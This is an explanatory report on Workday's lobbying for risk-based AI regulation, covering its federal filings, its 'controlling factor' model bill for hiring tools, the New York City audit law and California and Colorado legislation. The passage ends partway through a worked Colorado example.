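# Workday's public-policy team and its case for risk-based AI regulation

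## Workday's policy team and its lobbying record

Workday is a software company based in Pleasanton, California. Employers use its programs to recruit and pay staff, keep personnel records and manage their accounts, and many of those programs now contain AI. Since 2019 the company's public-policy team, led by Chandler Morse, has urged governments in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region to regulate some of that AI. The team favours risk-based regulation, which puts duties on the uses of AI most likely to harm people, including hiring, and few or none on the rest.

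A law of that kind would bind both Workday and its customers, and the wording would determine how much of the compliance work falls on each. So Workday has a stake in the wording, whatever it thinks of regulation in general.

### The product and the law

Workday's *Press Releases* for August 2026 report quarterly revenue of $2.649 billion, up 12.8% from a year earlier. In a job advertisement, *Public Policy Senior Manager* (2025), the company said it had more than 10,500 customer organisations, including over 60% of the Fortune 500. Workday also claims on its policy website that its software processes nearly one in three US job openings, but it gives no method for that figure. Even if the true share were much lower, a rule on hiring software would affect a good part of the American job market through Workday alone.

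Candidate Skills Match is the clearest example of a product such a rule would affect. Workday's *Concept* (2023), an entry in its administrator guide, explains that machine-learning software extracts skills from the job posting and from the applicant's form and résumé, then measures how well the two sets match. Skills the employer marks as required count more. The recruiter sees each applicant rated strong, good, fair or low, or marked "pending" or "unable to score". Employers can also let recruiters see which skills matched and which were missing.

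The calculation leaves out how recently an applicant acquired a skill, how long the applicant used it, and total years of work. In the 2023 version, an application could also be rated "low" or "unable to score" because it was in a language other than English or had too little information about skills. A "low" rating therefore did not always mean a poor match, though a recruiter in a hurry might read it that way.

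In the terms used throughout AI legislation, Workday is the developer, the organisation that designs and builds the tool, and the employer that switches it on is the deployer. The employer chooses which locations to exclude and whether recruiters see the scores. In its setup instructions, *Steps* (2026), Workday commits to keep testing the feature for "impermissible bias". It makes customers responsible for the legal duties that arise from their own use, including any testing or paperwork that anti-discrimination law requires.

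That is how a supplier would divide the work, and a legislature could divide it differently. Hiring is a standard example of a consequential decision, one about a person's access to something essential, such as a job, credit, housing or healthcare. A statute can settle who must test the tool and who answers to a rejected applicant, and courts are already taking up these questions in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit over the company's screening tools. The questions will matter more as the software does more. In a datasheet for its newer recruiting agents, Workday advertises that candidates are "instantly graded against job requirements" when a position opens.

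### Morse and the corporate affairs team

Morse came to technology from environmental policy. The author biography with Morse's *EU AI Regulation*, a post on Workday's blog, lists a bachelor's degree in environmental policy from Ohio State University, a master's in environmental science from the University of Maine, and more than thirteen years of work for Jeff Flake, an Arizona Republican who served in the House of Representatives and then the Senate. *Lobbying by WORKDAY, INC*, which the investigative news organisation ProPublica compiled from federal filings, shows that Morse held posts from legislative assistant to deputy chief of staff in Flake's House office, then served as legislative director and chief of staff in the Senate.

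On a podcast that Workday released in 2026, Morse said the move to the company came eight years earlier. Morse served there as vice president of public policy, also responsible for sustainability, and had become Chief Corporate Affairs Officer by 2026. "I'm a relationship lobbyist," Morse said on the same podcast.

Workday describes its chain of authority in its annual *Public Policy Advocacy Report*, whose latest edition covers 2025. The Chief Corporate Affairs Officer leads the policy team and works under the Chief Legal Officer. Both officers approve the company's policy positions and its political and lobbying spending, and no other employee may speak for Workday on policy without advance permission from one of them. A board committee of only independent directors receives an update once a year and approves the report. This gives the board some oversight of lobbying, but an annual update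 is light oversight when bills change within weeks.

The team works on federal, state and local policy in the United States and has staff in Brussels, the United Kingdom and Singapore. Morse announced an expansion to Canada for 2026. Morse says the team recruits "almost exclusively" from trade associations because people there are used to answering to members with their own expectations. The 2025 advertisement for someone to lead federal AI advocacy asked for at least eight years of experience, preferably in Congress or the executive branch. The duties included meeting legislators and regulators, writing position papers, managing outside consultants and taking part in trade associations "to shape positioning". Alongside work on AI safeguards, the advertisement listed working with business leaders on "regulatory changes that open new markets", an ordinary duty for a corporate lobbyist.

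Besides AI, the team works on privacy, cross-border data transfers, cybersecurity, sustainability, government IT, and workforce skills. Its policy argument on government IT is hard to separate from Workday's commercial interest, since the company argues that public bodies should replace old systems and sells the replacements.

The skills work is newer. Morse told the podcast that policymakers who once asked mainly about safeguards now also ask what AI will do to jobs. In response, Workday proposes fresher labour-market data, hiring by skills instead of degrees, and incentives for employers to retrain their workers. For the first two it wrote model bills, which are draft laws that an outside group offers lawmakers to adapt. Morse described talks about the skills bill with seven states, including Texas, California and Virginia, and said that parts of the labour-data draft had already appeared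 in federal legislation. The team also writes model bills on AI.

### How to read a federal lobbying report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires an organisation with in-house lobbyists to file a report, form LD-2, with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House within about twenty days of the end of each quarter. According to their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), each report must give a good-faith estimate of spending, the general issue areas, the specific issues with any bill numbers, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists active in each area.

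A person counts as a lobbyist here only if they make more than one contact with a covered official and lobbying takes up at least 20% of their time for the client over some three-month period. Preparation and research for a contact count towards the 20%. An executive who occasionally meets senators is not listed by name, but the cost of the executive's time still belongs in the total.

For the first quarter of 2026 Workday (2026) reported $300,000. Under the guidance, which asks for rounding to the nearest $10,000, that sum should include:

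- the pay and overhead of staff for the time they spent on federal lobbying
- fees to outside lobbying firms
- the share of trade-association dues that the associations spend on lobbying

The $300,000 figure leaves out state lobbying and campaigns aimed at the public, because Workday uses the accounting method that follows the Act's definitions. It covers every subject on which the company lobbied, with no separate figure for AI. Oprysko (2026) reported in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* that Washington lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the same quarter. Workday's total is modest by comparison, although the $53 million counts firms' fees and the $300,000 covers a single company's whole federal effort.

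Outside lobbying firms file their own reports on work that Workday also reports, so adding the two together counts the firms' fees twice in an annual total. Hilltop Advocacy's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) shows that the firm took on Workday as a client in February 2025 and described the subject as "Software as a service". The stock-data site Quiver Quantitative quoted the same issue when it announced $50,000 of Workday lobbying for the last quarter of 2025, so the figure looks like one outside firm's fee rather than Workday's total spending for the quarter. Workday's own advocacy report links to the four quarterly filings for 2025 but gives no annual total.

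### Three filings compared

Workday's *Lobbying Report* (2024), which Morse signed on 22 April 2024, covers the first quarter of that year. The April 2026 filing covers the first quarter of 2026, and Workday's *Lobbying Report* (2026), dated 20 July, covers the second. The next report was due on 20 October 2026.

| | April 2024 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue areas | Ten | Six | Six |
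| AI measures named | Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act (S. 3205) | None | Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026 (H.R. 8819); Great American AI Act, discussion draft |
| Executive bodies listed under headings that mention AI | Commerce Department, National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), White House offices, National Security Council, Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Commerce Department, NIST, White House offices | Commerce Department, NIST, White House offices, Labor Department |
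| Named lobbyists | Evangelos Razis, Matthew Pincus, John Sampson, Ciara McCarty | Matthew Pincus, John Mitchell, Charles Ladd | Matthew Pincus, John Mitchell, Charles Ladd |

The Risk Management Act, a proposal built on NIST's voluntary guidance for finding and managing AI risks, is the most consistent item in Workday's lobbying filings. It appears in 2024 and again, under a new number, in July 2026. In its April 2026 filing, Workday named only a workforce-training bill. By July it had added the two AI measures, a data-privacy bill, a labour-data bill, a proposed commission on the future economy, a bill on replacing old government computer systems, and the annual defence and appropriations bills.

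Immigration, trade, veterans' affairs and financial disclosure each had a heading in 2024 but not in 2026, although data flows and work with the Department of Veterans Affairs still appear under other headings.

The most interesting omission from Workday's two 2026 reports is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment-discrimination law. The agency appears repeatedly in the earlier quarterly filings that ProPublica compiled, and in 2024 Workday listed it among the bodies contacted on AI and related subjects. The forms have no space to explain the omission. Workday may have lost interest in the agency, the agency may have lost interest in AI, or the team may have had no business there in those six months.

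Pincus, a former legislative assistant to Representative John Carney, is the only named lobbyist who appears in all three reports. Morse is not listed as a lobbyist in any of them, though ProPublica found Morse on earlier ones, and Morse still files the reports as the responsible officer. The most likely explanation is the 20% test, since someone who runs a global team may well spend less than a fifth of their time on federal lobbying, but the reports do not confirm this. They do show that three names are a poor measure of how many people at Workday talk to officials.

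Organisations must list on the form the bills they lobbied on, but not whether they were for or against them, so the entry for H.R. 8819 would look the same if Workday had lobbied against the bill. The form also does not show which agency an organisation lobbied about each bill. The July 2026 filing lists the Labor Department and the Great American AI Act under one heading, but that does not prove that anyone discussed the draft with the department.

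Federal lobbying disclosures don't cover state capitals, where much of the lobbying on hiring AI takes place. In Virginia, for example, VPAP's *WorkDay Inc*, a page from a nonprofit that republishes the state's records, lists two employees and two outside lobbyists who registered for the company in 2025. One of the employees is a sales executive, and the entries mention software and technology but not AI, so they reveal little about what the company wanted. Lobbying abroad appears, if at all, in foreign registers such as Ireland's, where Lobbying.ie's *Workday Limited (Workday)* records meetings alongside a visiting delegation of congressional staff.

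### Political payments and trade associations

Workday has no political action committee, which is how American companies usually collect employees' money for candidates. It also states in the advocacy report that it gives no corporate money to candidates, parties, Super PACs or ballot campaigns in the United States.

Workday does give money to another type of political organisation, called a "527" after a section of the tax code. In 2025 it gave $100,000 each to the Democratic Governors Association and the Republican Governors Association. Workday requires both to keep the money in an operating account and not spend it on campaigns. This limits what the money can buy directly, but covering rent and salaries frees other money for elections. Workday also gave a total of $95,000 to three policy groups: the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Ripon Society and Engine.

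Trade associations are the larger channel. Workday discloses only the portion of its U.S. trade-association dues that went to lobbying or politics. That portion totaled about $314,000 in 2025, and full dues were presumably higher. More than two thirds of the disclosed amount went to two groups: BSA | The Software Alliance, which represents business-software makers, received $115,000, and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, received $101,250. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce received $14,000.

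The report lists 25 organisations outside the United States but gives no amounts for them. Most are industry groups such as DIGITALEUROPE and techUK. Two, the Queensland Labor Business Roundtable and the Queensland LNP Corporate Program, are named after the main parties in that Australian state.

An association speaks for many companies, so its position on an AI bill may differ from Workday's. Workday says it regularly reviews its associations' positions and, where they diverge significantly from its own on key issues, seeks to "actively engage with our membership organizations to drive alignment". Morse's office also reviews each membership annually as part of the budget. Workday gives no example of a disagreement and does not commit to dissenting publicly or leaving an association. An association's testimony is therefore weak evidence of what Workday wants, and some of the company's dues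 may pay for arguments that its own policy team is working against.

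## The rules Workday proposes for high-risk AI

Workday sets out its proposal in two main documents. *Towards Trusted Innovation* (2023) is a four-page paper of recommendations for US policymakers. The other is a confidential draft of a model bill for state legislatures, which a reporter obtained and described in March 2024 in The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. A regulator applying the proposal would look first at the decision and then at the tool's part in it. The duties to assess a tool and tell people about it would apply only if the tool met both tests.

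### Which decisions and which tools

In the 2023 paper, Workday asked lawmakers to focus on consequential decisions about access to essentials, including decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal. Workday also said that existing laws, such as those against discrimination, may already apply to AI and should inform any new rules.

By 2025 the company wanted a narrower definition. In comments to California's privacy agency, Workday (2025) asked the agency to delete the words "access to" so that the rules would cover only the provision or denial of a service, benefit or opportunity. It worried that "access to" would cover many minor uses that don't determine the outcome. The change matters in hiring, where software often affects which applicants employers consider long before anyone gets an offer.

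Workday also wants the rules to cover only tools that are the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision, and it praised AB 331, a 2023 California bill, for limiting its scope this way. Workday argues that software acting alone can make decisions faster and in greater numbers than a person can, and without a person's judgement. It also argues that someone remains accountable when there is a human in the loop, meaning a person who sees the tool's output and makes the final decision.

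The model bill states the test in a single line, which several state bills repeated with slight changes. According to The Record, the rules would cover only a tool "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to be the controlling factor" in such a decision. Read literally, the test depends on what the developer built and advertised, or on whether someone modified the tool. An employer that buys an advisory tool and always follows its ratings has not obviously modified it.

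Workday describes its own hiring tools as advisory. In its blog post *Trust by Design*, the company states that customers "retain full control and human oversight throughout their hiring processes". Workday could use this description to argue that the rules it proposes do not apply to its own recruiting software.

Workday was still proposing this test in 2025, when it offered California "principal basis" or "controlling factor" as alternatives to the agency's "key factor" and "primary factor". Elsewhere it has been more cautious about human oversight. Commenting on a draft of NIST's AI guidance, Workday (2022) accepted that no single practice is a panacea and asked for more advice on the "unclear expectations" placed on people who supervise AI. Scott's *Leading with Values in the Age of AI Regulation*, an article on Workday's website, advises companies to require human oversight as one safeguard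 on any AI that carries moderate or high risk. Under the model bill, that oversight can exempt a tool from regulation altogether.

### Impact assessments instead of audits

Under Workday's proposal, a covered tool needs an impact assessment. In an earlier submission to NIST, Workday (2021) described an assessment that covers the risks to individuals or society, a reasonable estimate of the size of the risk and the degree of harm, and the safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Developers would also record where their training data came from and test whether using it might lead to discriminatory results. At the time, Workday wanted a separate assessment for each AI system a developer creates. In 2023 it recommended assessments for high-risk tools.

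The developer and the deployer can each carry out their own assessment, and few outsiders would read the result. In its 2025 comments, Workday called assessments "useful internal tools" and opposed a Californian plan to make companies submit them to an agency every year. It argued that the agency would receive too many to tell which tools were dangerous. Workday wanted companies to hand over assessments on request instead, and to consult the agency when they cannot reduce a high risk. Under the 2021 plan, the public would have seen a policy from each company summarising how it governs its AI, and companies could have faced sanctions for misrepresentation.

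Workday called third-party audits promising in the medium and long term, but argued in 2023 that auditors had no agreed technical standards, common criteria or binding professional rules. Companies already write impact assessments under European data-protection law and several US state privacy laws, so lawmakers could require them immediately.

The complaint about standards has independent support. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of AI auditing, found that the rules under New York City's audit law leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

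Alan Davidson, who led the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, drew a different conclusion from the same immaturity. He called for compulsory independent audits of the highest-risk systems, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). But his examples were systems that affect physical safety or health, so it is unclear whether he would also require audits of hiring systems.

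Some standards have since been published, and Scott reports that Workday had a third party audit and certify its AI management system against ISO 42001, an international standard for AI governance. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so it can't show whether a particular tool rates one group of applicants lower than another.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, raised another objection to the assessments. He told The Record that a company assessing its own tool has a conflict of interest, while an auditor is at least theoretically impartial. Workday's spokesperson replied that impact assessments are a "tried and tested tool" and that public authorities would oversee compliance under the California bill the company supported. The long use of these assessments in privacy law shows that companies can produce them, but it is much weaker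 evidence that companies will record findings against themselves.

Workday proposes the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to address the lack of a common method. NIST developed this voluntary guidance at the direction of Congress, with companies, academics and civil society taking part, and released it in January 2023. Workday wants public bodies to adopt the framework and to require it of any vendor that sells high-risk AI to the federal government. It also asked NIST to explain how organisations can use impact assessments to apply the framework. Workday helped to develop the framework and was already building it into its own procedures, so it would have to change little to meet the purchasing rule.

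### Who knows what, and who must tell applicants

Workday divides the remaining duties between developers and deployers according to what each knows and controls. Laufer (2024) explained the reasoning in *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level*, a presentation for state legislators. A developer knows how it designed and trained the tool, but it doesn't make the hiring decision and can't see the deployer's data or settings. A deployer controls how it uses the tool, makes the decision and deals directly with the people affected. Both would therefore assess and manage risks. The developer would also have to give the deployer information, and the deployer would have to notify the people affected.

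The information would include the tool's intended purpose, acceptable uses, known limitations and the level of human oversight it needs. Workday told NIST in 2022 that a deployer can still create risks the developer could not foresee, for example by ignoring this information. This is a fair point, but deployers also lack information about the tools they use. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York's law discussed below, notes that employers and the auditors they hire usually lack direct access to a vendor's training data and internal systems.

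Much therefore depends on how much information the developer must provide. When California proposed that suppliers provide "all facts" a customer needs for its risk assessment, Workday called the duty onerous. It suggested requiring "necessary information and assistance" instead, taking into account the technology and what the supplier has available. An employer would then have to rely on its supplier's view of what was necessary.

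In 2021, Workday wanted deployers to tell people about the AI systems they deal with, the safeguards in place and any recourse, such as an appeal to a person. Developers would supply sample notices. Workday's 2023 recommendations leave notices out. On the company's 2026 podcast, Morse said it knew of nobody who uses AI in hiring and keeps it secret, and that the policy Workday advocates includes telling applicants how the AI works and what data it uses. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act added AI notice duties for employers from 1 January 2026.

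Scherer called gaps in the notice rules "the overarching No. 1 problem with all of these bills". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, explained to The Record that one such gap lets an employer avoid telling workers it uses a tool by saying the tool is not a controlling factor. Morse's later remarks come closest to a reply, and they support the critics' case as much as Workday's. If every employer already gives notice, a law could require it for advisory tools too at little extra cost.

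### Enforcement

The 2023 paper does not recommend who should enforce the rules. The model bill gives workers no right to sue under it, and Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that most people expect to be able to sue over discrimination at work. When The Record asked how the public could hold companies accountable, Workday pointed to California, where the bill it backed would put the state attorney general and the Civil Rights Department in charge of enforcement.

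Critics answered that such offices lack the staff and often the expertise to police AI in every workplace. Applicants could still sue under existing anti-discrimination law, as Workday's paper implies. But an applicant who never learns that an AI tool was involved will have trouble doing so, and could not sue merely because the employer had skipped its assessment.

### An invented example

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and a tool rates them all. It marks 120 strong and 180 good. A recruiter reads those 300, interviews 20 people and hires one, and nobody opens the other 700.

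This is what would follow for the employer and its software supplier, taking the model bill together with the duties in Workday's other papers:

| Duty | Tool counts as a controlling factor | Tool does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's impact assessment | Required | Not required |
| Employer's impact assessment | Required | Not required |
| Developer's information for the employer | Required | Left to the contract |
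| Notice to the 1,000 applicants | Required | Left to the employer |
| Assessments for the regulator | On request | None to request |
| Existing anti-discrimination law | Applies | Applies |

Only the rating mattered for the 700, so in ordinary speech it controlled the decision. But the employer could reply that a person chose everyone who got an interview and was free to open any file, and that the developer sold the tool as an aid and nobody had modified it. The employer has the better argument under the literal wording of the model bill, so the duties in the first column don't apply.

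### The objection to the controlling-factor test

Scherer told The Record that the test "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". Critics argue that no company will admit that software controls its employment decisions when the admission brings duties and no independent auditor can contradict a denial. Workday replied that lawmakers should separate decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses the AI's output and answers for the result. This distinction is reasonable and would exempt many harmless tools, but it doesn't address the critics' objection that employers get to decide which category their own decisions fall into.

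The same dispute arose over California's privacy rules. In a coalition letter, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) criticised a revised draft for covering only systems that "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. It argued that an employer with even slight human involvement in its decisions could certify that the rules did not apply to it.

*Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, a guide posted in 2026 by the trade union Communications Workers of America, lists "Workday Bills" under bad legislation. The union regards the bills as the industry's way of asking for regulation that does little to regulate it or protect workers. The union's own criteria cover systems that primarily make or assist in employment decisions, which would include the invented employer's tool regardless of who made the final decision. It also wants bias testing with corrective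 measures, human review on request, access to audit results and a right for unions to evaluate the systems themselves. Workday likewise proposed an appeal to a person in 2021, but its policy papers contain nothing like a right for unions to run their own tests.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 provides a partial test of the loophole objection. It bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

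As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on its output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a different conclusion

Workday cited New York's test in 2023 as an approach similar to its own. But New York's test depends on how the employer uses the tool, while the model bill's depends on how the developer built and marketed it or how someone modified it. The employer in the invented example would probably fall under New York's law, because it relied on the rating alone to set aside 700 people. In New York too, the employer is in practice the first to judge whether the law applies.

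For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as a job seeker might, between 24 October and 9 November 2023. They spent up to half an hour per employer checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list mainly of firms that hire Cornell graduates, plus leading providers of internships. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audit reports and 12 had posted notices that the students could find.

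Nobody can tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. The study lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing, some more innocent than others, including that the employer used no such tool, had decided the law did not apply, or had commissioned an audit and kept it private. Some employers may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply for jobs. The researchers named this problem "null compliance". Outsiders don't know which employers the law covers, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

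When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Some of the 23 may well have been right, but critics had predicted this pattern, and no job seeker could have checked the answers. *Null Compliance* recommends basing the law on what a system does, so that it covers any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Such a rule would cover Candidate Skills Match, Workday's rating feature, in every office that switched it on.

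The comparison with Workday's proposal is imperfect in one way that favours Workday, because New York makes employers publish figures that could help someone sue them. Of 386 ratios in the published audits comparing how groups fared, only nine fell below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. The assessments Workday proposes would stay largely private, so employers would have less reason to avoid them, but outsiders would have even fewer results to examine.

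In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached DCWP, as DLA Piper reports.

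All 32 companies had already published audits, so the review provides no evidence about employers that had declared themselves exempt. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. This supports Workday's warning that an audit requirement does not guarantee good audits. The responsible department also missed most of the problems even though it had the documents, which counts against leaving enforcement to a public office alone, as the model bill would.

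DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported.

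## What happened to the proposals in legislatures

Between 8 January and 15 February 2024, lawmakers in six states introduced AI bills with nearly the same controlling-factor test as Workday's model bill. Civil-liberties advocates saw the resemblance as a sign of the company's outsized influence. The evidence that Workday was involved in the bills is good for some states and very weak for others. The test did not last long in California, where Workday was most openly involved.

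### One draft, six bills

Morse described the campaign to a Maryland legislative committee on 25 October 2023. At the time, Workday had "active" discussions in at least five state capitals. Morse argued that states needed a common model so that their regulation "doesn't collapse under its own weight", and pressed lawmakers to follow Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind AB 331. The Record found that nobody had introduced a Maryland bill by March 2024.

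James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, had convened a working group of legislators from multiple states, which offered a way to reach many legislatures at once. The group had earlier helped an industry-friendly privacy law spread from Connecticut to many other states. A second Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the group on 1 March 2024. All six bills were public by then, so their wording cannot have come from that presentation.

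| State | Bill introduced in 2024 | Evidence of contact with Workday |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 8 January | Workday later said it had engaged directly in the state during 2024 |
| Washington | 8 January | The sponsor, Clyde Shavers, said he collaborated with Workday and other technology companies |
| Connecticut | 7 February | Maroney said Workday sent him its model bill and he considered its ideas |
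| Rhode Island | 7 February | None; Workday said it did not lobby there on AI governance |
| Illinois | 8 February | None; Workday said it did not lobby there on AI governance |
| California | 15 February | Bauer-Kahan's press release quoted Morse as "pleased to have contributed to its development" |

The evidence for Workday's part is strongest in California and Connecticut, where the sponsors themselves acknowledged it. In Washington, a Workday lobbyist had also testified in December 2023, alongside executives from Microsoft and Salesforce, so some of that bill's text may have come from other companies. The New York entry is based on Workday's *Working to Ensure Public Policy Builds Trust and Drives Innovation Forever Forward*, a post about its priorities for 2025. The post gives no dates, so Workday may have approached New York lawmakers only after the bill appeared.

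Workday left Illinois and Rhode Island out of that post, which is consistent with its denial. The drafters very likely shared a source, but the wording could have reached both states without a Workday lobbyist. AB 331 had been public since 2023, Workday's draft was circulating among lawmakers and their aides, and legislators talk to each other, as Shavers did with the California bill's sponsor.

### California: from endorsement to "support if amended"

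Workday supported AB 331 in 2023. Two Assembly policy committees passed the bill, but it died in the Appropriations Committee. The bill would have let individual Californians sue a deployer that violated it and required companies to send each impact assessment to the state's Civil Rights Department within 60 days.

Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2024 with AB 2930. The new bill gave individuals no right to sue, and the department would receive an assessment only if it asked for one. Both changes brought the bill closer to what Workday wanted. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, later wrote that tech companies "like Workday" had helped draft the bill.

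The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024), a staff analysis of a California bill for a hearing on 16 April, lists only three outright supporters: Workday, Microsoft and a group called Secure Justice. In its letter, Workday called the bill "a strong, pragmatic, and thoughtful regulatory framework". The California Chamber of Commerce and more than a dozen other business associations opposed it, and BSA, the software association that receives part of Workday's dues, wanted amendments first. Workday's support for the bill despite this opposition counts against the view that it wanted no regulation.

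According to the same analysis, unions and consumer groups had complained that an employer could escape the bill by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. Bauer-Kahan agreed to replace Workday's test, "controlling factor", with "substantial factor" throughout. The new phrase would cover a tool that influenced a decision without settling it, but not an algorithm too minor to change the result.

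According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024), the further amended version of 24 June defined a substantial factor as an element "capable of altering the outcome" of the decision process. It also no longer mattered how the developer had built or marketed the tool. People affected by a decision would get an explanation of the main reasons for it and a chance to correct wrong data. If an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, the developer could not supply the tool and the deployer could not use it until they had reduced the risk.

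Some of the June changes helped business. They replaced the bill's reference to "unjustified" treatment with "unlawful" discrimination and exempted assessments sent to the state from public-records requests. An employer that used an unmodified tool as its developer intended could skip its assessment if the developer had done one and supplied the required documents. This last change would have spared Workday's customers some work and made Workday's assessment more important.

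Workday then changed its position from "endorse" to "support if amended", citing earlier changes to the bill. "This is not an outcome we welcome," Morse told Pluribus News (*Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*). By the Senate hearing on 2 July, neither Workday nor Microsoft was listed as a supporter or an opponent.

The amendments that caused the change can only be inferred. The most likely is the removal of the "controlling factor" test. The test was central to Workday's model bill, and the company was still asking California's privacy agency for it a year later. The ban on supplying discriminatory tools and the new duties to explain decisions may also have contributed. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports moved in the opposite direction, from "support if amended" to full support, after Bauer-Kahan strengthened the bill.

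The Assembly passed AB 2930 by 50 votes to 14. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024) records seven rounds of amendment by 15 August, and the final version covered only employment, which is Workday's market. The Senate moved the bill to its inactive file, where it died without a floor vote.

### California after AB 2930

Bauer-Kahan's next bill, AB 1018, was further from Workday's proposals. As introduced in 2025, it covered any system used to "make or facilitate" a consequential decision. Developers would have had to hire independent auditors to check their compliance, and so would deployers whose systems affected 6,000 or more people in three years. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new scope more straightforward than "substantial factor". The new scope would plainly have covered a tool that rates applicants for a recruiter.

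Workday took no recorded position on the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2025 analysis does not list it among the supporters or opponents, although BSA opposed the bill. Bauer-Kahan then agreed to drop the audits for deployers and delay those for developers until 2030.

The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), an opposition letter that business groups sent that August, also omits Workday's name, but several of its arguments resemble the company's. The coalition wanted the bill to cover only systems that "fully replace human decision-making" and to refer to the "provision or denial" of opportunities. It also called the auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said developers could assess their own tools. The coalition went further than Workday on notices, asking for their complete removal.

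AB 1018 stalled at the end of the 2025 session. It returned in August 2026 in a much narrower form, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a bulletin from the Orange County business council OCBC. The last step listed on CalMatters' tracker page, *AB 1018*, is a 30 August order sending the bill to its third reading, the stage before a floor vote.

Unions had more success with SB 7, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported. In his veto message, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

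McNerney returned with a narrower bill, SB 947. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Employment* (2026) describes its terms as of June:

- An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker.
- If it relies primarily on one, a person must investigate independently, and the employer may not use a result that this person cannot corroborate.
- The worker receives a written notice and may ask for the data behind the decision, the name of the system's vendor and any completed impact assessment.

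The California Senate gave final approval to SB 947 on 31 August by 29 votes to 10, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947*. The bill is popularly known as the No Robo Bosses Act (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). After the vote, McNerney's office said it would be the first law of its kind in the country if enacted (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). On 30 September, Newsom signed the limits on the use of AI in firing, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

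Workday is not on either list in the June analysis or in the California Legislature's earlier analysis from April. BSA opposed the bill unless McNerney amended it.

A tool can fall outside Workday's model bill if a person is involved. Under SB 947, an employer that relies mainly on software must have a person check the result and do some investigating. But McNerney gave up SB 7's requirement to tell job applicants about automated systems, so the 700 applicants in the invented example whose files nobody opened would get no notice under SB 947.

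### Colorado: two laws and two tests

Colorado's governor approved SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, on 17 May 2024. It applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but less than two months before then the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

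Colorado's replacement law covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, including selection for a job. According to *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers* (Argento, Gordon and Wang, 2026), employers no longer have to carry out impact assessments, run a risk-management programme, review their tools every year or report discriminatory results to the attorney general. They must instead give notice before using a tool, follow a set procedure after a decision that goes against someone, and keep records for three years. The law also applies beyond AI to most software that processes personal data and produces an output, but it exempts calculators, many spreadsheets and tools that only organise information for a person to review.

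Suppose that all 1,000 of the invented employer's applicants live in Colorado. One person gets the job. Of the other 999 applications, nobody opened 700, the recruiter read and rejected 280, and 19 led to an interview.

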